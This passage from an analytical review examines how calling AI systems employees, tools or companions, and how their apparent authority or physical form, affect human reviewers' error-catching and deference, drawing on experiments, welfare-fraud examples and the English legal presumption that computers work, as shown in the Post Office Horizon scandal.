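Among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their charts, however, the AI-employee label lowered F1 by about 16 per cent relative to the AI-tool label, and managers asked for a second reviewer much more often. These results come from a March 2026 draft. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a July version subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight" has the same 16 per cent decline in this subgroup and very little change for most managers.

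### How far to trust the subgroup

The subgroup result and the null average are compatible. The draft estimates that F1 fell by 0.069 for 23 per cent of managers and rose by 0.015 for the rest, which would make the average change about −0.004. The small rise could easily be noise, and the fall may be too.

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the comparison between labels is still fair within the subgroup, but the subgroup is small. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers came from such firms, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 per label. In the draft, the estimated effect of the AI-employee label on F1 was 0.084 lower in the subgroup than elsewhere, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.16, so the difference could be trivial or almost twice the estimate.

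Researchers can also find a subgroup effect by chance if they test enough subgroups. Wiles and colleagues report splitting the managers in four ways, by organisation chart, daily AI use, technology industry and firm size. If the label affected nobody and the splits were independent, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one showed a significant difference in F1. The result for second reviewers is stronger evidence, since a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

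It is unclear whether the researchers planned the organisation-chart split in advance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the three characteristics used to balance the groups (field, frequency of reviewing and AI use at work), but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan, which might include the split, is closed to the public. In the draft, the team says it preregistered its outcomes, but doesn't say this about the split.

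In the researchers' favour, managers answered the question about organisation charts before they saw any label, so the label couldn't have influenced who ended up in the subgroup. It is also reasonable to expect the split to matter, because "AI employee" may sound like marketing to managers whose firms have none, but factual to those who see such agents on their organisation chart every day.

Even if the effect is real, putting AI on the chart may not be what causes managers to check less. Firms chose whether to do so, and those that did differ in other ways. For instance, 31 per cent of managers in the subgroup worked for firms with more than 10,000 employees, against 17 per cent of the others. The subgroup also had more middle managers and fewer executives. The researchers tested firm size, industry and AI use, and none produced the same pattern, but they report no such test for seniority.

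I would treat the subgroup effect as a good hypothesis that has passed one test rather than as a finding. A replication that recruited only managers from firms with AI on the organizational chart would be far more informative than further analysis of these data.

### What changed besides the label

The introductions differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the AI-tool group read that they had recently started using the tool themselves, while ALEX-3 had a name, a place on the organization chart and six months on the team. A manager might check ALEX-3's work less because it seems like an agent, because somebody else did the drafting, or because six months on the team suggests competence, which is closer to perceived expertise than to agency.

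The human employee helps to separate these explanations. Alex also had a name, a place on the chart and six months on the team, yet managers in the subgroup caught no fewer errors in Alex's work than in the tool's. So those details can't explain the decline by themselves. (The draft's appendix presents a separate test against the human-employee group, but it is the same regression with a different baseline. It necessarily returns the same figure of −0.084 and adds no new evidence.)

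Seeing work as someone else's isn't enough to make people check it carelessly. Managers in the human group, who reviewed Alex's documents, assigned 12 more points of responsibility to their team than managers in the tool group did, but on average they caught just as many errors. This result is hard to square with the explanation Wiles and colleagues suggest, which is that people who use a tool feel they are signing off on their own work, while people who supervise an employee feel that the producer is responsible for mistakes. In an interview with HCAMag, Wiles compared this to calling a spreadsheet Steve and then concluding that Steve made the mistake. Perhaps seeing work as someone else's makes people careless only when it comes from a machine they expect to be reliable, but the experiment doesn't test that.

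The increase in requests for a second reviewer can also be read in two ways. Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kind of kicking it down the road". However, a manager who has caught fewer than half of the errors should ask for help, and the stakes rewarded doing so. In the subgroup, the AI-employee label raised the share of managers whose choice about a second reviewer matched their actual performance by about 17 percentage points. Managers given that label did worse reviews, but they were also more likely to get a second opinion when they needed one.

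The extra reviewers could in principle make up for the missed errors. Suppose a second reviewer finds 37 per cent of the errors the first one missed. With the AI-tool label, half of the managers ask for a second reviewer, so the total share caught is 0.37 + (0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37), or about 49 per cent. With the AI-employee label, 72 per cent ask, and the total is 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37), also about 49 per cent. This assumes that the managers who ask are typical and that the label doesn't affect the second reviewer. Reaching the same total with the AI-employee label also takes 22 more reviews for every 100 managers.

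Many reviewers of automated decisions have no such backup. A caseworker with ninety seconds per claim may have nobody to ask, in which case nothing offsets the lower catch rate. The experiment didn't measure how large the drop would be in a welfare office, since the researchers recruited only from the private sector and tested people on a budget with planted mistakes. Wrongful suspensions may be harder to catch than wrong totals in a budget, because the error may not be visible until somebody telephones the claimant.

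### Press accounts of the experiment

Much of the coverage left out the subgroup. Several of the researchers work for the research institute of BCG, a consulting firm. BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and states that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors when AI was "framed as an employee". BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure. The March draft reports no average decline of that size. Its nearest figure is the subgroup's fall in recall, which is about 19 per cent. In their own short summary of the experiment, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also write that humanizing AI can reduce review quality, without mentioning which managers this applied to.

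Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune (*Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*) that managers in the AI-employee group were more worried about their jobs and had less trust in how their workplace would use AI. In the March draft, however, the label had no detectable effect on job worries. The worries and lower trust appear in the earlier survey, among managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate. This correlation could arise because firms that describe AI this way are also cutting staff.

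The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reported that managers missed errors in the AI employee's documents that others caught in a human's. Across all managers, though, the two groups performed almost identically. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for an MIT newsletter, gave a better account because it reported both the insignificant overall differences and the subgroup result. But it also said that managers were most careful with human work, which isn't true of the averages either.

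The draft suggests that most caseworkers wouldn't react to a new name for the fraud model, though a deployer who read only the 18 per cent figure might expect it to damage every caseworker's reviews. It also suggests that the danger may be greatest where the organisation has already built the agent into its formal structure.

### Beliefs change more easily than behaviour

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested agent framing with videos under five minutes long, each presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. In two experiments, with 470 and 604 American adults, people who watched the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

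In the second experiment, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Theta was wrong half the time, and half of its answers contradicted themselves. One answer said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then said that diving there is completely banned. The researchers measured how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

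Participants agreed with Theta 77 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75 per cent after the machine video, 74 per cent after the tool video and 76 per cent after no video. These differences are well within chance. So the companion video changed what people believed about language models without making them noticeably more reliant on one. This fits with *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), where people's tendency to anthropomorphise was almost uncorrelated with how much they relied on language models (correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.02).

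The machine video's one effect was to make agreement fall more when Theta contradicted itself. Among participants who had watched it, agreement fell from 87 per cent when Theta's answer was consistent to 57 per cent when it was contradictory, compared with a fall from 85 to 62 per cent across all participants. This part of the experiment most resembles error detection, because a careful reader could spot the contradiction without knowing anything about Port Royal.

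The tool video didn't have this effect, which counts against the idea that the word "tool" keeps people alert. The machine video explained how a language model produces text, while the tool video described what such models are good for. Perhaps people noticed more contradictions because they understood the mechanism, not because the label was less human. If so, an hour of training on how the fraud model computes its score might help caseworkers more than banning the name Casey.

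Another possible explanation is that a chatbot's conversation already makes a strong impression, so a label may add little. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent, responsive text, much as people see faces in clouds. A label might matter more when a system gives only a score, because people then have little else to go on, but neither Wiles and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested such a system.

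### First-person speech, doubt and reasoning

The null result from Hou and colleagues covers only how a system is described, but a system can also seem like an agent because of how it talks. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of the design of humanlike language models, reports experiments in which "I" and emotional language made outputs seem more credible and less risky. When the system performs badly, the same cues can make people angrier because they expected more of it. These findings are about impressions and satisfaction, so they don't show whether people check the system's work less.

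First-person speech can also help oversight when it conveys doubt. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if it contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. The phrase is very humanlike, since it implies a speaker with a state of mind, but it still made people more careful, presumably because it gave them information about the answer. A fraud model that displayed "I'm not sure about this one" for every score near the cut-off might get more scrutiny than one that displayed 0.27, provided that its expressions of doubt matched its actual errors.

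The evidence on displayed reasoning is mixed. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They followed the wrong suggestions significantly more often when the system also displayed its reasoning as text. Highlighting the relevant passages had no such effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted others' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, tasks closer to the decisions that welfare departments and courts make. Analyses written by a language model didn't significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong predictions, whether the analyses appeared all at once or in sequence.

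The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of text, and either difference could explain their conflicting results. Neither experiment isolates the effect of perceived agency. Written reasons may make a system seem to think, but they are also arguments, and a bad argument can persuade people even if they regard its source as a calculator. To separate these effects, researchers could show all participants the same reasons, describing them to half as the thoughts of a named agent and to the other half as text generated by software.

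### Why designers prefer the word "tool"

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. Interviewees repeatedly distinguished tools from teammates, though the interviewers hadn't brought up either. They were generally comfortable with a language model as a tool, by which they meant that a person reviewed its output, made the final decision and answered for it. One software engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

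They were more hesitant about using a model as a teammate. When a model contributed to the reasoning, they found it harder to say who was responsible for the outcome, and some teams delayed or dropped systems that worked well technically. Others liked having a teammate for brainstorming, where a bad idea does little harm and a person still picks among the results. Several described redesigning a workflow, for example by narrowing the model's task or adding a review step, until the model's role was clear enough. One engineer recalled that the breakthrough came from clarifying the role rather than improving the model.

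These interviews show how designers think, but they don't measure whether anyone catches more errors. Designers called a system a tool when someone was already checking it, so the label may be a result of the controls rather than their cause. A department that renamed Casey "the screening tool" but kept the ninety-second reviews would have adopted the designers' word without the controls they cared about.

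Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, gives managers what sounds like the opposite advice, to treat AI agents less like new technology and more like employees. By this Fuller means giving them defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, with humans responsible for oversight. Wiles and colleagues recommend much the same precautions for firms that use AI employees, including a named person who answers for each agent's work. They disagree with Fuller about whether the employee comparison helps people adopt these practices or gives them an excuse to be less careful. A department can avoid the question by giving its fraud model a written remit, a responsible manager and a yearly evaluation without telling the caseworkers that it is a colleague.

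## Does a system's apparent authority make its output harder to overrule?

A caseworker could see the fraud model as a plain calculation and still approve everything it suggests because he assumes it knows more than he does. Lack and colleagues would expect this, since they argue that perceived knowledge drives deference and humanlike cues only make it possible. If they are right, dropping the name Casey would do little to reduce deference, but telling caseworkers that 73 of every 100 claimants who score 0.27 are innocent might reduce it a lot.

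Researchers could separate the effects of apparent authority and apparent agency by studying systems that have only one of them, such as a widely respected impersonal score or a chatty assistant that few people trust.

### Authority without a personality

Lack and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians saw a medical AI system's outputs alongside several kinds of explanation. Many clinicians failed to notice when two explanations prioritised opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some said, "the model must know something I don't". The study predates the current generation of chatbots, so fluent conversation can't explain this reaction.

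That supports the claim that perceived knowledge drives deference. It fits less well with the claim that humanlike cues enable deference, since these clinicians deferred without many such cues. Lack and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether instruments can be epistemic authorities. They define an epistemic authority, roughly, as someone or something that a rational person would expect to reach a more accurate conclusion than their own. They say that people don't usually treat calculators and clocks as authorities in this sense, because instruments have no expertise or judgment, but they later give the calculator as an example of something to which many people grant epistemic authority. A fraud score is hard to classify as either an instrument or an authority, because it looks like an instrument reading but estimates whether someone is honest.

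In another of their examples, a washing machine keeps underestimating how long its cycle will take, and its owner soon stops believing the display. The caseworker rarely gets such feedback. When he suspends an innocent claimant who doesn't appeal, nobody tells him he was wrong, and the file looks the same as one for a correct suspension. A score could therefore keep an authority it never earned because the people who rely on it don't learn of its errors.

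Conversely, a system could be talkative but have little authority. If Casey displayed a warm apology for its mistakes every morning, caseworkers might like it and still check everything. The correlations that Colombatto and colleagues found for ChatGPT suggest the same.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021) compares how physicians rated diagnostic advice with how they used it. Physicians read chest X-rays alongside advice from human experts, some of which the researchers labelled as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse under either label. So if a department surveys its caseworkers and finds them sceptical of the fraud model, the model's errors could still be influencing their decisions.

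### Following, missing and avoiding

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists automation bias among the proposed explanations for overreliance, or relying on a system beyond its capabilities. Automation bias produces two kinds of error.

In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker might approve the suspension of a woman's payments although her tenancy agreement shows that the house move in her record never happened. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as an underpayment in another claimant's file. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found both errors in a simulated flight task. Participants with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid missed events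 that it failed to announce, and followed its instructions when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

In the benefits office, the procedure can also cause omissions. Claims that score below 0.25 never reach a caseworker, so training caseworkers to resist automation bias wouldn't help them notice problems with those claims.

People can also rely on algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative, particularly after seeing it make an error. Ibrahim and colleagues treat underreliance and overreliance as opposite failures, and the same office could easily have both. A caseworker who once suspended a family's benefits because of a wrong score might ignore later scores that are accurate, while a colleague accepts every score.

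The third pattern, selective adherence, is harder to see in the statistics. It means following advice that matches one's expectations or stereotypes and questioning advice that doesn't. Suppose the model wrongly flags 200 claimants, half of whom fit a caseworker's idea of a typical fraudster. He catches 20 of the 100 errors about people who fit and 60 of the 100 about people who don't. His overall catch rate of 40 per cent looks like moderately good oversight. But 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged claimants who fit the stereotype lose their money, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't, even though the model made the same number of errors about each group.

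### What public officials did

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signals from other sources that contradicted the prediction.

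In none of the three experiments did people follow the algorithm more than the human expert. This is good evidence that the word "algorithm" didn't make people more deferential, but it doesn't show that they resisted bad advice. People who follow every expert too readily, human or machine, would produce the same result. It matters little to the woman with the suspended payment whether the caseworker would have deferred just as much to a human fraud specialist.

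The result is consistent with Lack and colleagues' argument. The Dutch experiments and the X-ray experiment both compared a machine with a human who had expert standing, so the sources differed in whether they were human but much less in apparent expertise. People followed both sources to a similar degree. A fuller test would also vary expertise, for example by attributing the same prediction to a trainee, a specialist, an untested program and a validated one.

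The second experiment found selective adherence. People followed advice more when it agreed with a group stereotype, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this was because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had made officials more aware of the danger. In that scandal, the authorities wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in training or caution, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade as officials become less aware of the danger.

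### Faulty answers to reasoning questions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make its answers right or wrong at random.

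In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people consulted an AI assistant on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answers were right, and about 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Time pressure in the second experiment, and payment for correct answers with feedback in the third, changed overall accuracy, but faulty answers still lowered it. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, which was more common among people who trusted AI more.

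The figures also show why people might reasonably keep consulting such an assistant. If *q* is the share of its answers that are right, and the two effects stay the same size, the average change in accuracy is

25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 15

percentage points. This is positive whenever the assistant is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. A person who surrendered to a mostly accurate assistant would get better scores, and would probably have no idea which of their answers were wrong.

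The experiments show deference more clearly than they show its cause. The assistant was conversational and presumably also seemed knowledgeable, so they don't separate the effect of humanlikeness from that of authority. The participants also weren't professionals working on familiar cases. Expertise may help, since Lack and colleagues cite dermatology experiments in which explanations, including ones from language models, increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians better resisted incorrect advice. But a caseworker who has learned a lot about tenancy fraud over fifteen years may not have any expertise in spotting an inaccurate probability estimate.

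### When it is right to defer

Deferring to a better judge is sensible. Suppose the system is right in a share *s* of cases, the reviewer alone in a share *r*, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

*s*(1 − *r*) / [*s*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *s*)].

If the system is right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no decision, the reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, then the system is right in about 69 per cent of the cases where they disagree (0.18/0.26). A reviewer who knew nothing else should defer to the system, and a department that punished reviewers for deferring would get worse decisions.

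But a good reviewer often knows something that the model didn't take into account. If he has telephoned the landlord and learned that the house move never happened, the model's overall accuracy of 90 per cent is no longer a reason to defer to it. He would need to know how often the model is right about claimants whose records contain a false house move, and that could be far below 90 per cent.

Someone must also have measured *s* properly. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies claiming that AI systems outperform clinicians, which found that only a tiny fraction had a design that could support the claim. They don't think reviewers need to understand how a system works internally. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do for particular patients. By the same reasoning, a caseworker could legitimately rely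 on an opaque fraud model if somebody had tested it on claimants like his.

They also warn against inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. A program that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may do poorly with rare diseases or with scans from a different population. The benefits office could make this mistake if managers bought a model that detected organised identity fraud well and used it on people who forgot to report a change of address.

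### Authority that the organisation confers

So far, the caseworker has deferred because of something he believes about the model. He may also comply when he thinks its suggestion is probably wrong, if the form makes it hard to disagree. The model's authority over the outcome then comes from the form rather than from his trust in the model.

Let *q* now be his estimate of the chance that a suggestion is wrong. Let *F* be what it costs him personally to follow a wrong suggestion, *O* what it costs him to override a right one, and *J* the effort of justifying an override. If he minds only these costs, he overrides when

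*q* > (*O* + *J*) / (*F* + *O*).

| Cost of following a wrong suggestion (*F*) | Cost of overriding a right one (*O*) | Cost of the justification (*J*) | He overrides when he is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% sure it is wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% sure |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 87.5% sure |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Never, even if certain |

The situation in the third row is probably quite common. If the caseworker suspends an innocent claimant, he can say that he followed the system, and the claimant may never complain. If he pays someone who later turns out to be a fraudster, the override is recorded under his name. Training about automation bias would not change these incentives. The figures are invented, and a conscientious caseworker will also care about the claimant, which raises *F*.

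A default can also make a system's output harder to overrule, with less visible pressure. During a backlog, payments will stop if the system suspends them unless a caseworker objects, but continue if he has to confirm each suspension. Defaults can also remove the human step altogether. Lack and colleagues note that the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, replaces routine human approval of generated code with review by an AI model by default.

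Official approval affects people's beliefs about a system as well as their incentives. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the argument that organisations which treat AI systems as authoritative encourage overreliance by signalling that oversight is unnecessary or impossible. A certificate may deserve some weight, but only for the version, task and kind of claimant that the testers examined. A caseworker can't learn any of these from the label "Certified by government specialists". The label also makes overriding the system feel like disagreeing with the specialists, which is hard to do with only ninety seconds to decide.

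### The presumption that computers work

In criminal cases, courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which is an unusually explicit example of institutional authority. In the foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a minister summarised the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not.

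Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the document inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the presumption that computers work properly replaced these requirements in 2000.

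The presumption can be rebutted, and in principle the threshold is not very high. According to the Ministry of Justice, if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that the evidence a defendant needs is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system, which often belongs to the other side.

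The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, based on figures from its accounting software, Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as missing cash. Faults in the software had produced false figures, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900 and notes that many sub-postmasters went to prison for theft and false accounting.

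People could defer to Horizon without imagining that it had a mind, since it didn't converse and its output was an account balance. This makes it a strong example of authority without agent framing, but a poor test of Lack and colleagues' psychological theory, because judges and juries were also applying a legal presumption. The presumption wasn't the only cause of the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose problems with it. A defendant who had seen the Post Office's records of known faults could have rebutted the presumption. The presumption made the concealment more damaging, because courts accepted Horizon's output unless there was evidence against it.

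Presuming that a generally reliable system is right in a particular prosecution also creates a statistical problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that out of 100,000 monthly branch accounts, the software creates a false shortfall in 100, and another 50 have a shortfall because someone stole money. The software is right about 99.9 per cent of the accounts, but prosecutors look only at those with shortfalls, and two-thirds of those are false. The presumption is therefore weakest in the cases that reach court because of an anomaly. The same reasoning applies to a fraud model, because people act on its output only when it flags a possible fraud.

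### What should replace it

The strongest argument for the presumption is practical. Prosecutors now use digital material in many cases, including high-volume ones such as driving offences. The Ministry of Justice points out that if section 69 returned today, it could cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. The ministry proposed limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, such as Horizon or automated fraud detection, and excluding material that a device merely captures, such as photographs and emails. It would also exclude breathalyser readouts, even though a breathalyser computes its reading.

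Section 69 could also miss design flaws. A flawed program may run exactly as its makers built it, so a witness could honestly say that the computer was operating properly while every total was wrong. Probable Futures, a group of academics, calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated in a submission, and warns that reform will fail without money for expertise and judicial training.

In the United States, the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require anyone offering AI output in court to show that it rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case, according to the National Law Review. In May 2026, however, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* recommended no action for the time being. The committee had revised the rule and planned to study it further.

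In the House of Lords, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to change how English law treats computer evidence. Her first amendment, in February, would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The redrafted version would have removed the presumption that computers work correctly, but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Otherwise, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

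| Rule | Who has to show what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69 | Whoever relies on the document: no reason to think misuse made it inaccurate, and no fault that affected it | Replaced in 2000 |
| The presumption | The opponent: that the software may have malfunctioned. The other side must then prove that it worked | In force since 2000 |
| Chakrabarti's second amendment | After a reasonable challenge, the court must be reasonably satisfied of reliability | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
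| Proposed US Rule 707 | Whoever offers AI output: sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied | Under further study in May 2026 |

The second amendment was more workable than section 69, because a court wouldn't have needed proof about every undisputed email. But it made an exception for evidence that nobody could reasonably challenge. A sub-postmaster with no access to Horizon might have been unable to challenge its figures, and the exception might then have let them in. The amendment did require court rules to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge reliability, so its effect would have depended largely on whether those rules gave defendants access to the system. Beeban Kidron, another supporter, asked the government how, under whatever process it chose, people could contest a glitch without such access.

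Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but said that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament). Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister that described stricter rules in other countries: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication through a statutory process. Arbuthnot observed that the criminal courts in those countries were still functioning.

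In Westminster Brief's transcript, one peer complained that the government had had enough time, because its call for evidence had closed in April 2025. Another recalled a 2022 parliamentary inquiry into new technology in the justice system, which found much enthusiasm for the tools but less commitment to evaluating them thoroughly.

Changing the rules of procedure may not be enough to remove the presumption that software worked correctly. When the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee met on 12 June 2026, it had no item on computer evidence, but it agreed in discussing expert witnesses that its rules could not determine whether evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law. By analogy, the committee could perhaps require prosecutors to disclose known faults or give notice of the software they rely on, but courts would still start from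 the presumption.

The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee cites in rules it made on 29 June. In September, the ministry's page for its call for evidence still showed no outcome, although the ministry had promised to publish a summary of the responses. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force in late 2026. In the March debate, the Labour peer Kevan Jones, Lord Beamish, said that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the branch software that preceded Horizon. The person whose conviction was under appeal had died, and an elderly husband was continuing the case.

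## Does a system's physical or documentary form make it harder to contest?

Sub-postmasters encountered Horizon only as figures in an account, but a welfare department could use a robot at the front desk to tell claimants about its fraud model's adverse findings. Figures and robots are both examples of materiality, but they raise different problems. A robot might sway a claimant during a five-minute conversation, while a figure can stay in a file for years, where people who know nothing about its origin can act on it.

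Most of the experiments are about robots, although claimants are far more likely to meet a file.

### Robots in the room

Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, asked people to move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People readily greeted and cooperated with the robot either way. But when it was in the room, they kept further away from it and were more likely to carry out an unusual request, such as throwing books into the trash (an example given by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*).

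That result is the most relevant to oversight, since people ought to question an odd instruction. But it is ambiguous, because someone who throws away a book when a robot asks may assume that whoever runs the laboratory wants it gone.

Robinette and colleagues' *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) describes an experiment in a simulated emergency. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway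 they had come in through.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. In smaller follow-up tests, people questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

However, every participant met a physical robot, so the experiment can't show what the body contributed. An illuminated arrow might have worked just as well. The robot had an official-sounding label, and the researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure". The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered: participants may have sensed no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. A later paper from the same line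 of research, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), still called the influence of the robot's human-likeness speculative. People also don't always obey such robots. In the simulations that *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes, they often followed the crowd instead.

### What later experiments found

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how long people kept obeying a coach. Sixty participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images with the coach either beside them or on live video. The coach was a human, a small humanoid robot or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. The first four times a participant tried to stop, the coach urged them to continue, in increasingly insistent words adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience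 experiments.

People carried on for an average of 936 seconds with a coach in the room and 700 seconds with one on video. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), but just reached it when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first trying to stop (p = 0.047). The number of images people examined didn't differ significantly. Both averages include the human coach, so the difference in time, if real, may have little to do with robots. The type of coach mattered much more, as people obeyed the human for 1,292 seconds, the humanoid for 574 and the Roomba for 588.

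Holbrook and colleagues found no effect of physical presence on people's decisions. In their first experiment, 135 people in a mock drone mission judged whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians. A life-sized robot, either physically present or projected onto a screen, then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgment 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. If they had switched equally often when they were right and when they were wrong, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent, so they kept some useful judgment of their own. People rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent, but they didn't follow it significantly more.

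Reviews disagree about whether a robot's physical presence changes how people respond to it, partly because they use different methods. *The benefit of being physically present* surveyed 33 experiments, looked at the direction of their results, and concluded that robots are more persuasive in person. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, pooled effect sizes and found no significant difference between physical and virtual robots in how humanlike or socially present they seemed, or in how engaged people were. But each of these analyses included only about ten studies, whose results varied widely, so a body could still matter in some settings. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,944 participants, found no significant effect on acceptance, which included trust. None of the three reviews shows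 whether people object less to a decision when a robot delivers it.

I expect a robot at the front desk to make at most a small difference to how much people defer to the system. In Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, with 423 people online, one version of the system was a plain machine that gave its verdicts only in a text box, which is roughly what a caseworker sees. People reversed 65.1 per cent of their judgments when this version disagreed with them, compared with 67.9 per cent when an expressive humanoid did.

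### When a score becomes a fact about someone

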